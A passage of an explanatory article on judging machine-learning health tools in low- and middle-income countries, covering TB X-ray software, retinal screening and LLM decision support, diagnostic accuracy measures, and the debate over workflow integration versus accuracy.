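# Judging machine-learning health tools in low- and middle-income countries: fit with clinical work and algorithm accuracy

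## Machine-learning tools and the clinics that use them

Machine-learning (ML) tools for health care are programs trained on data to classify, predict or advise. Some score chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB), and others comment on a clinician's notes while the patient is still in the room. Health ministries, charities and private clinic chains are introducing these tools in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), which the World Bank classes below high income, mainly because those countries have few doctors and very few specialists. Buyers usually ask first how often a tool's answers are right. Some researchers argue that they should also ask how well it fits the daily work of the people who will use it. Judging that argument requires knowing something about the clinics, the software and what counts as a right answer when a program separates sick people from healthy ones.

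### Who provides the care

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues cite both figures in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* to explain why people who are not doctors provide so much of the region's primary care. National averages also overstate the supply of health staff in rural areas, because staff concentrate in cities (Our World in Data, 2026). Even counting nurses, Nigeria has only 1.95 skilled health workers per 1,000 people, despite having one of the continent's largest health workforces, according to *We just have to help*, a study of Nigerian community health workers. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends at least 4.45.

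In Kenya and Uganda, much of the work goes to clinical officers, non-physician clinicians with a three-year diploma who see patients independently. Couper, Ray and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa*, trace the Kenyan post to 1928 and its diploma to 1967. After the diploma, clinical officers complete an internship of one year in Kenya or two in Uganda, then examine, diagnose and treat patients in clinics, health centres and district hospitals. They outnumber doctors in both countries. Ajayi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems*, count 25,400 clinical officers and 12,792 registered doctors in Kenya in 2021, and 13,627 clinical officers and 7,793 active doctors in Uganda in 2022. Linley (2024), in *Family Health Clinical Officers*, reports that Kenya has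 about 200 family doctors for a population of over 54 million.

Nigeria trains no clinical officers. Its rural clinics rely on community health extension workers, who have about three years' training. In Couper and colleagues' review of four countries, these workers and the community health officers who supervise them made up 42% of Nigeria's primary care staff, while nurses made up 8%. Extension workers attended 90% of births in primary care. They treat patients by following standing orders, which *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era* describes as algorithms for clinical care. A decision tool on a phone would therefore add to a set of rules the worker already follows.

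People disagree about how well these workers' schooling prepares them. Some officials and educators interviewed by Couper and colleagues thought that the clinical officers' course covered only half of the conditions officers met at work, yet most of the workers called their basic training adequate. The same article cites a systematic review in which patients did about as well with mid-level workers as with doctors, though the reviewers rated the evidence low. It is clearer that many of these clinicians make decisions with no senior colleague to ask. Reaching a clinic also does not guarantee good care. Agweyu and colleagues note that 60% of deaths in LMICs from conditions that health care could have treated occur among people who had already entered the health system. There are therefore shortages of both people to do specialist tasks and support for people making hard decisions, and the two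 main families of ML tool roughly correspond to these shortages.

### Image readers and decision support

Image-reading tools do the work of scarce specialists. The most common in LMICs is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that scores a chest X-ray for signs of TB. X-rays are important for detecting TB because symptoms are a poor guide. In modern surveys from Africa and Asia, 40–79% of people with infectious TB did not report classic symptoms such as a long cough, according to *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. Radiologists to read the X-rays are in short supply in the same places.

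In CAD screening, a technician takes a digital X-ray, perhaps with a battery-powered unit that fits in a car, and the software scores how likely TB is, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. A score above a threshold the programme has chosen beforehand counts as positive. Anyone with a positive result gives sputum for a molecular test, which detects the bacterium itself and settles the diagnosis. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières did this in a crowded district of Manila from October 2022. It screened over 20,000 people, about 100 a day, and nearly 5% had confirmed TB. More than 60% of those had reported no symptoms. *Scanned* also notes that WHO does not recommend CAD for children under 15, that CAD is less accurate in people who have HIV or have had TB before, and that a poor image can produce an unreliable score without the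 software flagging the problem.

Retinal readers work the same way. A nurse or technician photographs the back of the eye, and the software grades the picture for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. People with a high grade go to an eye specialist, and the others return later for another photograph.

The other family of tools is decision support. The older ones apply fixed rules that programmers copied from clinical guidelines, such as "if the child coughs and breathes faster than this rate, treat for pneumonia", rather than learning from data. When built into an electronic medical record (EMR), the computer system in which a clinic keeps patients' notes, orders and results, these tools can help clinicians follow the guidelines more closely. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the tools' limited effect in LMICs to rigid logic, heavy data entry and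 weak links with routine work.

Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can process notes and write advice, remove some of that burden because clinicians can write freely instead of filling in boxes. But most of their training text comes from rich countries, where diseases and available drugs differ, and they sometimes state falsehoods confidently. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that leading models such as GPT-4o scored 12–20 percentage points lower on medical reasoning in African and South Asian languages than in English. That gap may have changed since GPT-4o's release in 2024, but speech in real clinics is harder for models to handle than benchmark questions. Indian health workers, for example, mix English terms into Hindi sentences, which a model trained on standard text can misread.

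### Acting alone and advising

Machine-learning health tools range from autonomous to advisory. An autonomous tool's result triggers the next step without a clinician interpreting the case first. An advisory tool gives a suggestion that a clinician may accept, change or ignore.

CAD can be nearly autonomous. WHO (2025) maintains a conditional recommendation that programmes may use it "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, so a score can send someone for a molecular sputum test without a doctor looking at the film. The score cannot start treatment by itself because the molecular test comes first. The LLM tool that Agweyu and colleagues studied at Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of primary care clinics, is advisory. It works inside the clinic's EMR and comments on what the clinical officer has entered, but the officer still decides.

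The same software can be used at different points on this range. In Manila the physician used CAD to help interpret X-rays, but another programme could run the same product with no physician present. The two programmes would differ in deployment design, meaning the decisions about who uses the tool, when, on what equipment, and what happens after each result. Workflow integration is the degree to which the tool is built into the steps, records and duties of health workers' ordinary day.

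### What "accurate" means

Clinical validation tests whether a tool's output is correct by comparing it with a trusted reference, in real patients or their data. For TB, the reference is usually a laboratory result from sputum. The basic measures are calculated from four counts: true positives (sick people the tool marks positive), false negatives (sick people it misses), true negatives (healthy people it clears) and false positives (healthy people it marks positive).

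Sensitivity is the share of sick people the tool marks positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people it marks negative. Both depend on the threshold for a positive result, so a single pair of numbers describes the tool at only one setting. Lowering the threshold catches more sick people but also sends more healthy people for unnecessary tests, and raising it does the reverse.

To compare tools across all thresholds, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at each threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so a tool no better than guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* covers 483 South Africans who shared a household with someone who had drug-resistant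 TB. Three CAD products had AUCs of 0.87, 0.88 and 0.91 for TB already present at the start of the study. Only 23 people had it, so the margins of error overlap almost entirely and the products' ranking means little.

The South African study also shows how much the software's measured accuracy depends on the reference test. Among people whose scores were above the recommended thresholds but whose routine sputum test was negative, more than 30% later proved to have TB, either on more thorough sputum testing or during several years of follow-up. An evaluation using only the routine test would have counted these people as false positives.

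None of these measures answers the question a clinician faces, which is whether this person with a positive result is really ill. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are true:

PPV = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people flagged by a tool who have the disease, depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have it. In a community screen of 1,000 people, 2% of whom have TB, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would find 18 of the 20 people with TB and wrongly flag 294 of the 980 without it, giving a PPV of about 6%. Among 1,000 people at a clinic for persistent cough, where 15% have TB, the same tool would find 135 of the 150 people with TB and wrongly flag 255 of the 850 without it, giving a PPV of about 35%.

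| Out of 1,000 people | 2% prevalence | 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 20 | 150 |
| True positives | 18 | 135 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 15 |
| False positives | 294 | 255 |
| All positives | 312 | 390 |
| Positive predictive value | 6% | 35% |

The software is the same in both columns, but a positive result is about six times as likely to be correct in the second. Whether the first column's 6% is too low depends on what happens after a positive result. If it leads to a sputum test, the programme runs about 17 tests for each case it finds. Testing everybody without the software would take 50, so the software avoids two-thirds of the tests but misses two people with TB. If a positive result led straight to months of TB drugs, 94 of every 100 people on treatment would not need it. A clinic that can run only 40 molecular tests a week would have trouble with the number of tests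 in either column, which accuracy figures don't measure.

The example also makes the tool look better than it should, because it holds sensitivity and specificity constant. In practice, both can shift with patients' other illnesses and with the X-ray machine. Min and colleagues add that scores differ between versions of the same product and that many users do not know they can change the threshold.

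### Four things to measure

An evaluator can measure four things about a tool. The first is whether its output is correct. The second is how staff use it, including whether they switch it on, look at the result, and act on it or dismiss it. The third is whether it changes care, for instance who gets a test, a prescription or a referral, and how soon. The fourth is whether it changes patients' health, including cures, relapses and deaths.

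Each can go well while the next goes badly. In the 2% example, suppose a third of the people with positive X-rays go home before giving sputum. Only about 12 of the 18 people with TB whom the software found would then give a sample, though its sensitivity is still 90%. The others are lost along the care pathway, the sequence of steps from a patient's arrival to completed treatment, and a study that stops at the X-ray will not record this. Routine statistics often miss it too. In *Policies, practices, opportunities and challenges for tuberculosis screening*, Macpherson, Miller and colleagues (2025) surveyed national TB programmes and found that 89% of those that screened recorded how many people they diagnosed, but only 49% recorded how many had been eligible for screening. Only 39% collected all seven figures that WHO recommends along the pathway.

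Tools may also change the workforce. Health-worker capacity is the number, skills and independence of the people who provide care and maintain its systems. Deskilling, in which workers lose a skill because a tool now does the task, would reduce this capacity even if all the tool's scores were correct.

### How far the tools have spread

TB software has spread furthest, or at least its spread is the best documented. Macpherson and colleagues received survey responses from 60 countries, which carry 82% of the world's TB burden. Of the 42 that screened by X-ray, 14 used CAD, and only four of those used it for most of their screening. Programmes cited cost, weak infrastructure and poor connectivity as the main obstacles, and 11 programmes had not heard of CAD. The article appeared in 2025, but the responses were collected between December 2021 and March 2022, within about a year of WHO first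 recommending CAD.

By March 2026, AI was reading X-rays in over 22 countries where the Global Fund pays for TB programmes, according to Sands's *A New Front Line* (2026). Sands runs the Global Fund, a large international financier of work on AIDS, TB and malaria, and wrote as an advocate. His figure also doesn't show how many machines each country has. Still, the tools are clearly spreading. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that more than 20 computer-aided detection (CAD) products were on sale by early 2025 and that WHO approved six of them that June. Field reports have followed, including MSH's *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Screening for TB Case Finding* (2026) from Ethiopia, where health services have historically found fewer than 80% of TB cases.

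Language-model tools are at an earlier stage. Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health* listed 258 organisations in late 2025 and judged that 73 very probably used the most advanced kinds of model. It could confirm only 25 of the 73 as active in LMICs, compared with 39 of 72 organisations using older methods. The search took a few days and covered only English sources, so the shares are rough. PATH, a global health non-profit, describes projects in several countries, including a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy in Hindi and Telugu for India's village health workers. It also says far less is known about frontline clinicians' experience of such tools in LMICs than in richer settings, where over half of clinicians report using AI.

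Equipment counted as purchased may not be in use. An ultraportable X-ray unit with accessories, CAD and an extended three-year warranty costs up to $100,000. Min and colleagues have seen CAD systems in some countries go unused or be used incorrectly because nobody had provided protocols or follow-up support.

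## The argument for judging tools by how they fit clinical work

Mathur, Purkayastha and Gichoya (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Global Health*, argued that researchers were designing and testing ML tools for poor countries in the wrong way. Varoon Mathur was then at the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre at New York University, Saptarshi Purkayastha worked on health informatics in Indianapolis, and Judy Gichoya was a Kenyan radiologist and programmer at Emory University. They collected no new data for the short paper, which they presented at a machine-learning workshop in April 2020. They reasoned from OpenMRS and DHIS2, two older software systems that African health services had used for well over a decade. They concluded that moving work to a tool that operates apart from health workers "may only have limited short term gains for diagnosis" and may reduce capacity building,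 the growth of a country's own ability to provide care.

### Why researchers measure accuracy

The argument starts from the shortage of experts, the usual reason for building software that reads medical images. If the problem is a missing radiologist, the natural test is whether software can match one, so researchers report AUC and compare the software with doctors. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2017 chest X-ray program that its developers called "radiologist-level". They write that the shortage "necessarily" leads to such experiments. This overstates the point, because a TB programme without radiologists can also count the people it diagnoses, as Médecins Sans Frontières did in Manila. But accuracy is the easiest result to produce, because researchers can measure it on stored images without visiting a clinic.

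Six years later, the gap lies partly in where researchers work. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 91% of evaluations of AI in clinical settings took place in hospitals or specialist centres, and all were in high-income countries. It also reports that most randomised trials of AI measure effects on care or on patients. Until recently, though, almost none of this outcome research came from clinics like those in Kenya or Nigeria.

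Mathur and colleagues then argue that a high AUC need not lead to better health, which is hard to dispute. Susanto and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI support made no significant difference to how well emergency call operators recognised cardiac arrest. They also describe software that distinguishes strokes caused by clots from those caused by bleeding, which helps dispatchers decide when to send an air ambulance. The same software would change very little in a region without helicopters. A researcher writing for Stanford University (2025) notes that even a perfect diagnosis does no good if it calls for surgery or an antibiotic that isn't available.

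A rough calculation suggests that better diagnosis alone would leave most patients without appropriate treatment. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that health workers in the African region diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and give appropriate treatment in only 40% of those. About 25 of every 100 patients therefore get both a correct diagnosis and appropriate treatment. If a tool made every diagnosis correct but clinicians still treated only 40% of correctly diagnosed patients appropriately, that number would rise to 40. If diagnosis stayed as it is but every correctly diagnosed patient received appropriate treatment, it would rise to 62. These are regional averages, and a good diagnostic tool might improve treatment too.

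Accuracy can also mislead when the data come from a time of rationing. Around 2000, HIV programmes short of money started drug treatment only in the sickest patients, whose count of certain white blood cells had fallen to about 200. As funding grew, programmes raised the cut-off to 350 so that people could start earlier. Records seldom include the reason a clinician waited. Mathur and colleagues warn that a tool that applied the old rule at scale could cause harm. Such a tool would still agree closely with the records used to test it.

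### A growing workforce

Mathur and colleagues then question whether software should replace missing experts at all. They note that more than 40 countries have shrinking working-age populations, which gives rich countries a reason to automate. Africa's labour force, by contrast, should overtake Asia's by the end of this century. They conclude that using ML to make up for missing expertise has "little justification in the context of a growing workforce".

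This is the weakest step, because young people must be trained before they can fill health jobs. The number of health workers in the African region grew quickly, from 4.3 million in 2018 to 5.72 million in 2024, but WHO estimates that this is only 46% of what the region needs. An earlier WHO factsheet (2025) put the need at 9.75 million workers in 2022 and 11.82 million in 2030, an increase of about 260,000 a year. African institutions produce about 325,000 health graduates a year, so the rise in need would absorb most of them even if they all found jobs and nobody retired or emigrated. WHO has cut its projection of the 2030 shortage, but only from 6.1 million to 5.85 million.

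The outlook for the next decade is similar. African health ministers agreed in August 2026 to add 3 million health workers by 2035, according to WHO's *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers*, which warns of a shortage above 6 million by then if countries do not act. The plan aims to halve the projected shortage, according to Down To Earth's *Africa adopts plan to add 3 million health workers by 2035*, so even complete success would leave the region about 3 million workers short. These figures cover all health workers together, and radiologists and eye specialists take far longer to train than most. A forecast for Africa also cannot show what will happen in the Philippines or India, where health services use the same tools.

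The WHO figures support a better version of the demographic point. In 2024 about 943,000 trained health workers in the region had no job, and in some countries more than half of new graduates were unemployed or in precarious work. Hiring all 943,000 would cover about a sixth of the shortage projected for 2030. A ministry that buys software because it "has no staff" may have unemployed nurses and no money to pay them. WHO estimates that closing the whole gap would cost $4–6 per person per year. For a country of 50 million people that is at least $200 million a year, enough to buy about 2,000 portable X-ray units with CAD at $100,000 each. It is easy to see why funders like the machines, but a nurse can also deliver babies and treat malaria, and the X-ray unit needs somebody to operate it.

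### Two systems that lasted

Mathur and colleagues take their positive model from OpenMRS and DHIS2, neither of which uses ML. They chose them because the published ML projects in poor countries were validation studies, which did not explain how a tool became part of a hospital's work.

OpenMRS is free, open-source software for building medical record systems, so anyone may read, use and change its code. Gichoya tells its early history in the interview *Building an open medical records system for the developing world* (2016). Joe Mamlin, an Indiana University physician treating HIV patients in Eldoret, in western Kenya, kept their data first in a spreadsheet and then in a small database with a limited number of rows. His son Burke, a doctor and computer scientist, saw the problem on a visit, and a group of physicians who could program sketched a replacement during a conference break. The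 Regenstrief Institute in Indiana and the charity Partners In Health supplied the first two programmers from late 2004, according to FLOSS Manuals' *Our Response*, the community's own account. Outsiders began contributing because the materials were public.

*User Perceptions and Use of an Enhanced Electronic Health Record in Rwanda* explains that nearly all OpenMRS installations share the same core, and each adds modules for its own needs, typically 35 to 45 of them. Clinicians could therefore change the software without waiting for its original programmers. Gichoya was one of these clinicians. As a medical student in Eldoret, frustrated by the disorder of caring for hundreds of HIV patients, she met a visiting OpenMRS developer who was training local people, and she joined the project. Later she installed the system at a clinic in Kibera, a Nairobi slum, with a hospital helper named Peter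 who had no computing skills. She could have finished sooner alone, but in 2016 the system was still running, the oldest of her installations, and Peter had nearly completed a computer science degree and had opened a computer school in his village.

DHIS2, the District Health Information System, gathers health statistics, along with census and community data, so that managers can see what is happening across a district or a country. It began in South Africa, where the Health Information System Programme (HISP) aimed to reduce the health inequalities left by apartheid. Anti-apartheid activists and public health officials worked on it with programmers from the University of Oslo. HISP also taught thousands of South African health workers to develop and maintain the system, and Mathur and colleagues think this training helped it spread to other countries.

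Both systems have grown since 2020. OpenMRS's *Our Impact* counts more than 8,100 sites in over 80 countries, up from the "hundreds" of facilities in 42 countries that Mathur and colleagues reported, and says that mainly local organisations run the installations. DHIS2's *HISP Centre releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that DHIS2 has gone from 67 countries to 133, seven of which launched national systems in 2025. It also describes new work on AI, including models that predict climate-sensitive diseases. Both organisations report their own figures, and a country can count as a user however much it uses the software, but few health software projects have lasted this long in poor countries.

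It is less clear why they lasted. Mathur and colleagues credit the users who helped design them, but both systems were also free to license and had the backing of rich-country universities or charities. We can't tell from two surviving systems how often projects designed with users fail. Much of the evidence also comes from insiders. Gichoya co-wrote the main study they cite on OpenMRS's success, and Burke Mamlin co-wrote another. By 2016 Gichoya was dissatisfied. She could not find developers to help with a radiology system for poor countries, and she and other OpenMRS veterans were starting a new community, LibreHealth, to move development closer to the places that used the software.

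### The time it takes to train a developer

Building with users takes a long time. Mathur and colleagues write that training an OpenMRS developer took close to 24 months, by which time the developer was probably receiving offers of better-paid work. They give no source for the 24 months. The closest independent evidence comes from a course that Seymour, Tang and colleagues describe in *Training Software Developers for Electronic Medical Records in Rwanda* (2010). After Rwanda's health ministry decided in 2006 to use OpenMRS nationally, Partners In Health tried a three-month course for six students. Most of them still needed a lot of supervision to write software for OpenMRS, and organisers of DHIS training in Ethiopia and Mozambique had found much the same.

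The Rwandans then lengthened the course to 11 months. Forty computer science graduates sat an entrance exam and ten won salaried places. In the last two months they wrote modules that local clinics had asked for, such as one that alerted clinicians when a patient's data called for immediate action. To reduce the loss of trained people, each student also had to work for the health ministry for two years afterwards. Given the 11-month course, the 24 months may be somewhat high for graduates studying full-time, though the order of magnitude looks right. Digital Square's *OpenMRS creating a pipeline of experts to transform digital health* (2020) also describes an OpenMRS fellowship in which experienced developers each mentored one or two less experienced ones.

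Mathur and colleagues take the long training as evidence that tools need trained people around them, and conclude that an ML tool that bypasses those people will not last. But the long training can also give a clinic that cannot find or keep a programmer good reason to buy a finished product that needs none.

### When a system adds work

Their example of poor integration comes from an institution in western Kenya, where staff kept paper and electronic records side by side for years. Paper costs rose, providers entered the same data twice, and the records ended up incomplete. Separate clinics made things worse because none of them held the whole record. A woman with HIV would enrol in the electronic system, move to the antenatal clinic when pregnant and return to the adult HIV clinic after the birth, while her child went to another clinic.

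Double entry was common beyond that one institution. Clinics that adopted KenyaEMR, an electronic record for HIV care, at first had to fill in both the health ministry's paper card and the electronic version, and also had to type in each patient's old records, according to *The impact of routine data quality assessments*. An American-funded programme put KenyaEMR into 341 facilities between 2012 and 2014. KenyaEMR is a version of OpenMRS, the system that Mathur and colleagues recommend as a model, so a platform that users helped design may still not suit a particular clinic. The duplication was also useful, because paper kept care going when the electronic system was down. Mathur and colleagues note that electricity could fail for weeks and that backups sometimes failed too.

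When an ML tool that reads X-rays shows its score on a separate screen, someone has to copy the score into the patient's notes, and if nobody has time, the score is lost. A result sent by text message may reach someone other than the patient, because in many households the head of the family owns the phone.

### From medical records to ML tools

The conclusion depends on a comparison between different kinds of software. OpenMRS holds a whole clinic's records and needs continual changes by people who understand the clinic. A CAD product does one narrow job, and its users mostly need to know how to take a good image, choose a threshold and act on the score. It may therefore need less local programming skill than a record system, although Min and colleagues' reports of unused CAD systems show that its users still need training and support.

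Mathur and colleagues also did not measure any loss of capacity. They inferred it and did not explain how it would happen. It could happen in at least two ways. Clinicians could lose a skill (deskilling) or never acquire it, and direct tests of this have had mixed results that depend on the task. Governments could also budget for less training and hiring because a tool seems to fill the gap, which studies of individual clinicians would not detect. The evidence on OpenMRS concerns a third group, programmers, so it is of little use for judging whether nurses or clinical officers become less able.

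Mathur and colleagues also concede that pairing ML with experts is difficult. A poor health system cannot recruit several specialists to work beside a program, and the program is expensive too. They cite a kidney disease tool that cost nearly $220,000 to validate and integrate in one American hospital system. Some companies give a hospital free access in return for labelled data, but in LMICs such deals would favour specialist hospitals in large cities. With replacement and expert partnership both ruled out, the remaining option is to support the people who already provide care. Mathur and colleagues recommend this, favouring records and information systems that make existing staff more capable over "stand-alone systems" such as image readers that compete with clinicians.

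### Where nobody reads the X-ray

Supporters of faster deployment compare AI with the care patients would otherwise get. Vota (2025), a co-founder of the technology and development website ICTworks, argues in *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* that in many LMICs the choice is "between AI-assisted care and no care at all". Vota thinks traditional training will never produce enough doctors in these countries, so withholding AI that outperforms the available alternatives is as indefensible as withholding any other life-saving treatment. Large funders use similar but milder language. When the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million to a programme for 1,000 African clinics, Bill Gates wrote that AI "can be a gamechanger" where health workers are scarce, according to Reuters' *Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries* (2026). The Global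 Fund has supported AI for TB since 2018, and the World Economic Forum's *How we can harness AI for a healthier, more equitable world* (2025) credits it with expanding access and testing.

The case is strongest for X-rays. Even where only 2% of people have TB, CAD can find most of them while avoiding about two-thirds of the sputum tests. If a programme can't afford to test everybody and nobody can read the films, it may otherwise find only the people with obvious symptoms. The gain may be "short term" because it builds no skills, but the people cured stay cured and stop infecting others. Where nobody reads X-rays, there is no film-reading skill to lose. Many of the people now sick would die before a country could train enough radiologists.

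That reasoning weakens when someone is already doing the task. A Kenyan clinical officer sees patients with or without software, so an advice tool should be compared with the officer working alone rather than with no care. Even for X-rays, whether anyone already reads the films depends on the place, and a ministry can check. An X-ray tool also adds care only if sputum tests and drugs are available afterwards.

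Vota also wants tools to work alongside staff. He wants local communities to take part in design, workers to learn when to distrust a tool, and community health workers to support TB patients after software has read the X-ray. He disagrees with Mathur and colleagues mostly about timing, since he would deploy and adapt tools immediately and they would build the surrounding capacity first. One reader, Chris Zielinski, asked in a comment on the essay how AI would save staff if a physician must be present whenever a clinic uses it.

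Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, arguing that AI working alone may soon provide better care in cognitive medical tasks than physicians who use it. Medical Economics quotes their claim that where AI consistently beats humans, AI alone also "surpasses human-AI hybrids". Mathur and colleagues had assumed the reverse, based on a study in which 13 radiologists working through a shared AI platform did better than either the radiologists or the software alone. The essay by Emanuel and colleagues is not specifically about poor countries, and one of its authors is the technology investor Vinod Khosla. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, answers that medicine's decades of quality improvement give reason for caution. If the essay is right about some tasks, keeping a clinician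 in charge of every result would give patients worse care in those tasks, and trials comparing the two arrangements would have to measure the difference.

### How the argument has changed since 2020

Recent writers have kept the concern with daily work and mostly dropped the demographic premise. Brey, Gitau and colleagues (2026), in *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, published in *The Lancet Primary Care*, start from a global shortfall of about 10 million health workers and describe AI as a way to extend the staff that exist. They propose five tests for ministries and funders:

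- Does the tool help at the clinician's hardest moment, for instance when a nurse who sees 70 patients a day must spot the one in danger?
- Does it help staff to see patients whom fragmented records miss?
- Does the evidence come from ordinary clinics, and does it include consultation time, referrals and outcomes as well as accuracy?
- Can staff understand, check and correct its output?
- Does it protect workers, or does it make them liable for errors that they could not prevent?

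They think failure on any one of these should slow expansion. Two of the four authors work for the Gates Foundation, so at least some people at a major funder of these tools accept much of the 2020 argument. GeekWire reports that the foundation and OpenAI also present their African programme as a way to help health workers, not replace them.

Susanto and colleagues offer eight design principles, from choosing a clinical problem before choosing AI to giving advice that a clinician can act on locally. They add that clinics usually have to change to fit the tool too, for example by entering data in a more structured way, so a tool that required no change might not work reliably. They also recommend comparing a clinician who has the tool with the same clinician without it, rather than comparing software with doctors. In Indonesia they applied the principles to a prototype that estimates the risk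 of heart disease. It improved risk assessment and the prescribing of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and it sped up decisions. It has not yet been shown to affect care in ordinary practice.

A tool inside a digital record needs electricity, internet and digital notes, as *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* found in Kenya, and many primary care clinics still work on paper. If funders insisted on full integration with an EMR, the tools would go first to the clinics that are already best equipped. *AI supported diagnostic innovations for impact in global women's health* (2025) suggests a less demanding standard: tools should run offline, match local workflows and come with staff training and clear rules for referral. A battery-powered X-ray unit with CAD and a paper referral slip could meet this standard.

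### What the argument predicts

None of these later articles measures a loss of capacity either. The 2020 argument does, however, make claims that data could contradict.

1. Treatment should depend more on deployment design than on small differences in accuracy. Among sites using CAD, the share of people with TB who start treatment should vary more between sites with the same product than between products with slightly different AUCs.
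2. The same tool should help more patients when staff use it within their ordinary records and duties than when it runs separately. Researchers could assign clinics to the two arrangements at random. Equal results would mean that integration was not worth its cost.
3. Gains from a separate tool should fade, particularly once the project's outside money and support end. Testing this takes several years of follow-up, and a steady gain would count against the phrase "short term".
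4. Clinics with a separate tool should end up with less capacity than similar clinics without one. Researchers would have to test clinicians with the tool switched off and also count posts and training places, because a government could cut hiring while the remaining staff kept their skills.
5. Tools that health workers helped to design should stay in use longer than tools that they did not. A fair test must include abandoned projects, which seldom publish their results.
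6. The opposing case predicts that where nobody does a task now, an accurate tool will increase the number of people treated even with little integration, provided that tests and drugs are available, and that the increase will last. Mathur and colleagues could accept the increase, since they allow for short-term gains in diagnosis, but they would not expect it to last.

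## Studying the clinic and testing accuracy there

Testing those predictions would take years. A ministry or clinic network that must choose a tool now can learn much sooner from clinical validation and deployment design, which address different questions and require different people.

| | Clinical validation | Deployment design |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How often is the output correct in patients like ours? | Who will use the tool, when and on what equipment, and what will happen after each result? |
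| Who can answer it | Specialists and laboratory staff who supply the reference, with a statistician | Nurses, technicians, clerks, managers and patients |
| When | Before results affect care, and again after a change of software, machine or patients | Before purchase, and again in the first weeks of use |
| What it produces | Sensitivity, specificity and a threshold | Written steps for staff, training, an equipment list and a rule for failed or doubtful results |

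*Planning an artificial intelligence diabetic retinopathy screening program* reports that a team planning AI eye screening for a primary care setting produced protocols, teaching documents and workflows. Calculating an AUC would not have produced any of these. Still, studying the clinic and testing accuracy affect each other. The threshold set during validation determines how many people the clinic must test each day, and lighting, which is part of deployment design, affects the photographs and therefore the accuracy.

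### What to look for before buying

The cheapest way to study a clinic is to follow patients from entry to exit for a few days and record who sees them, in what order and for how long. In *Designing AI Algorithms to Suit Local Context*, Muhammed, Matiza and Delahunt recommend assessing each facility's infrastructure, patient numbers and staff, and listing its exact equipment. Their examples come mostly from African health projects. Zimbabwe has 30 radiologists, more than half of them in the capital and none in rural districts, so the country has trained lay workers to operate digital X-ray and CAD. In Kenya, radiographers review the CAD output and send difficult cases to a radiologist at a referral hospital. Even with identical software, the two countries would need different instructions, training and rules about whom to call. *It depends* (2024) describes how designers who worked with radiology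 sites in Kenya and Denmark made three versions of one AI prototype to explore what would be useful in each place.

The time a tool takes matters as much as which staff use it. If a nurse sees 60 patients in an eight-hour day, each visit can last 8 minutes. A tool that adds 4 minutes per patient adds 4 hours of work a day. The clinic must then find those hours from other staff, see 40 patients instead of 60, or cut something from the visit. If the tool also saves the nurse 3 minutes of paperwork per patient, it adds only one hour a day. A buyer can only work this out by timing visits in the clinic, preferably on its busiest morning.

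An observer should next check whether staff can darken or light the room as the camera requires, how often the power fails, and how long an image takes to upload when the waiting room is full. Equipment also varies. The cameras in Thailand's national eye screening programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, and Muhammed and colleagues report that many African regions have old film X-ray machines that technicians converted to produce digital images.

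Small supplies can also stop a project. One malaria team replaced the oil on its microscope slides with glass coverslips, which suited the device. The team then found that remote clinics had trouble getting coverslips. Another malaria project relied on a fluorescent stain that worked very well in the laboratory. At the first field test, the clinical teams explained that the stain was impractical, and the project closed. Talking with those teams at the start would have revealed the problem at far lower cost.

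The last things to record are where a result goes and how far a patient has to travel because of it. If the nearest eye specialist is half a day away, each false positive costs a patient a day's wages and a bus fare, so choosing the referral threshold partly means deciding how many patients will make that trip unnecessarily.

### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Google's field study in Thailand is a good example of what observers can learn this way. Thailand had 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, or one for every 22,500 patients, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year for diabetic retinopathy. Google's tool graded retinal photographs with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. These figures come from MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

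*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses in eleven clinics used the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited the clinics, in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work, while a separate study measured the system's accuracy on patients who had agreed to take part. Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, gives these details in Google's own account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020).

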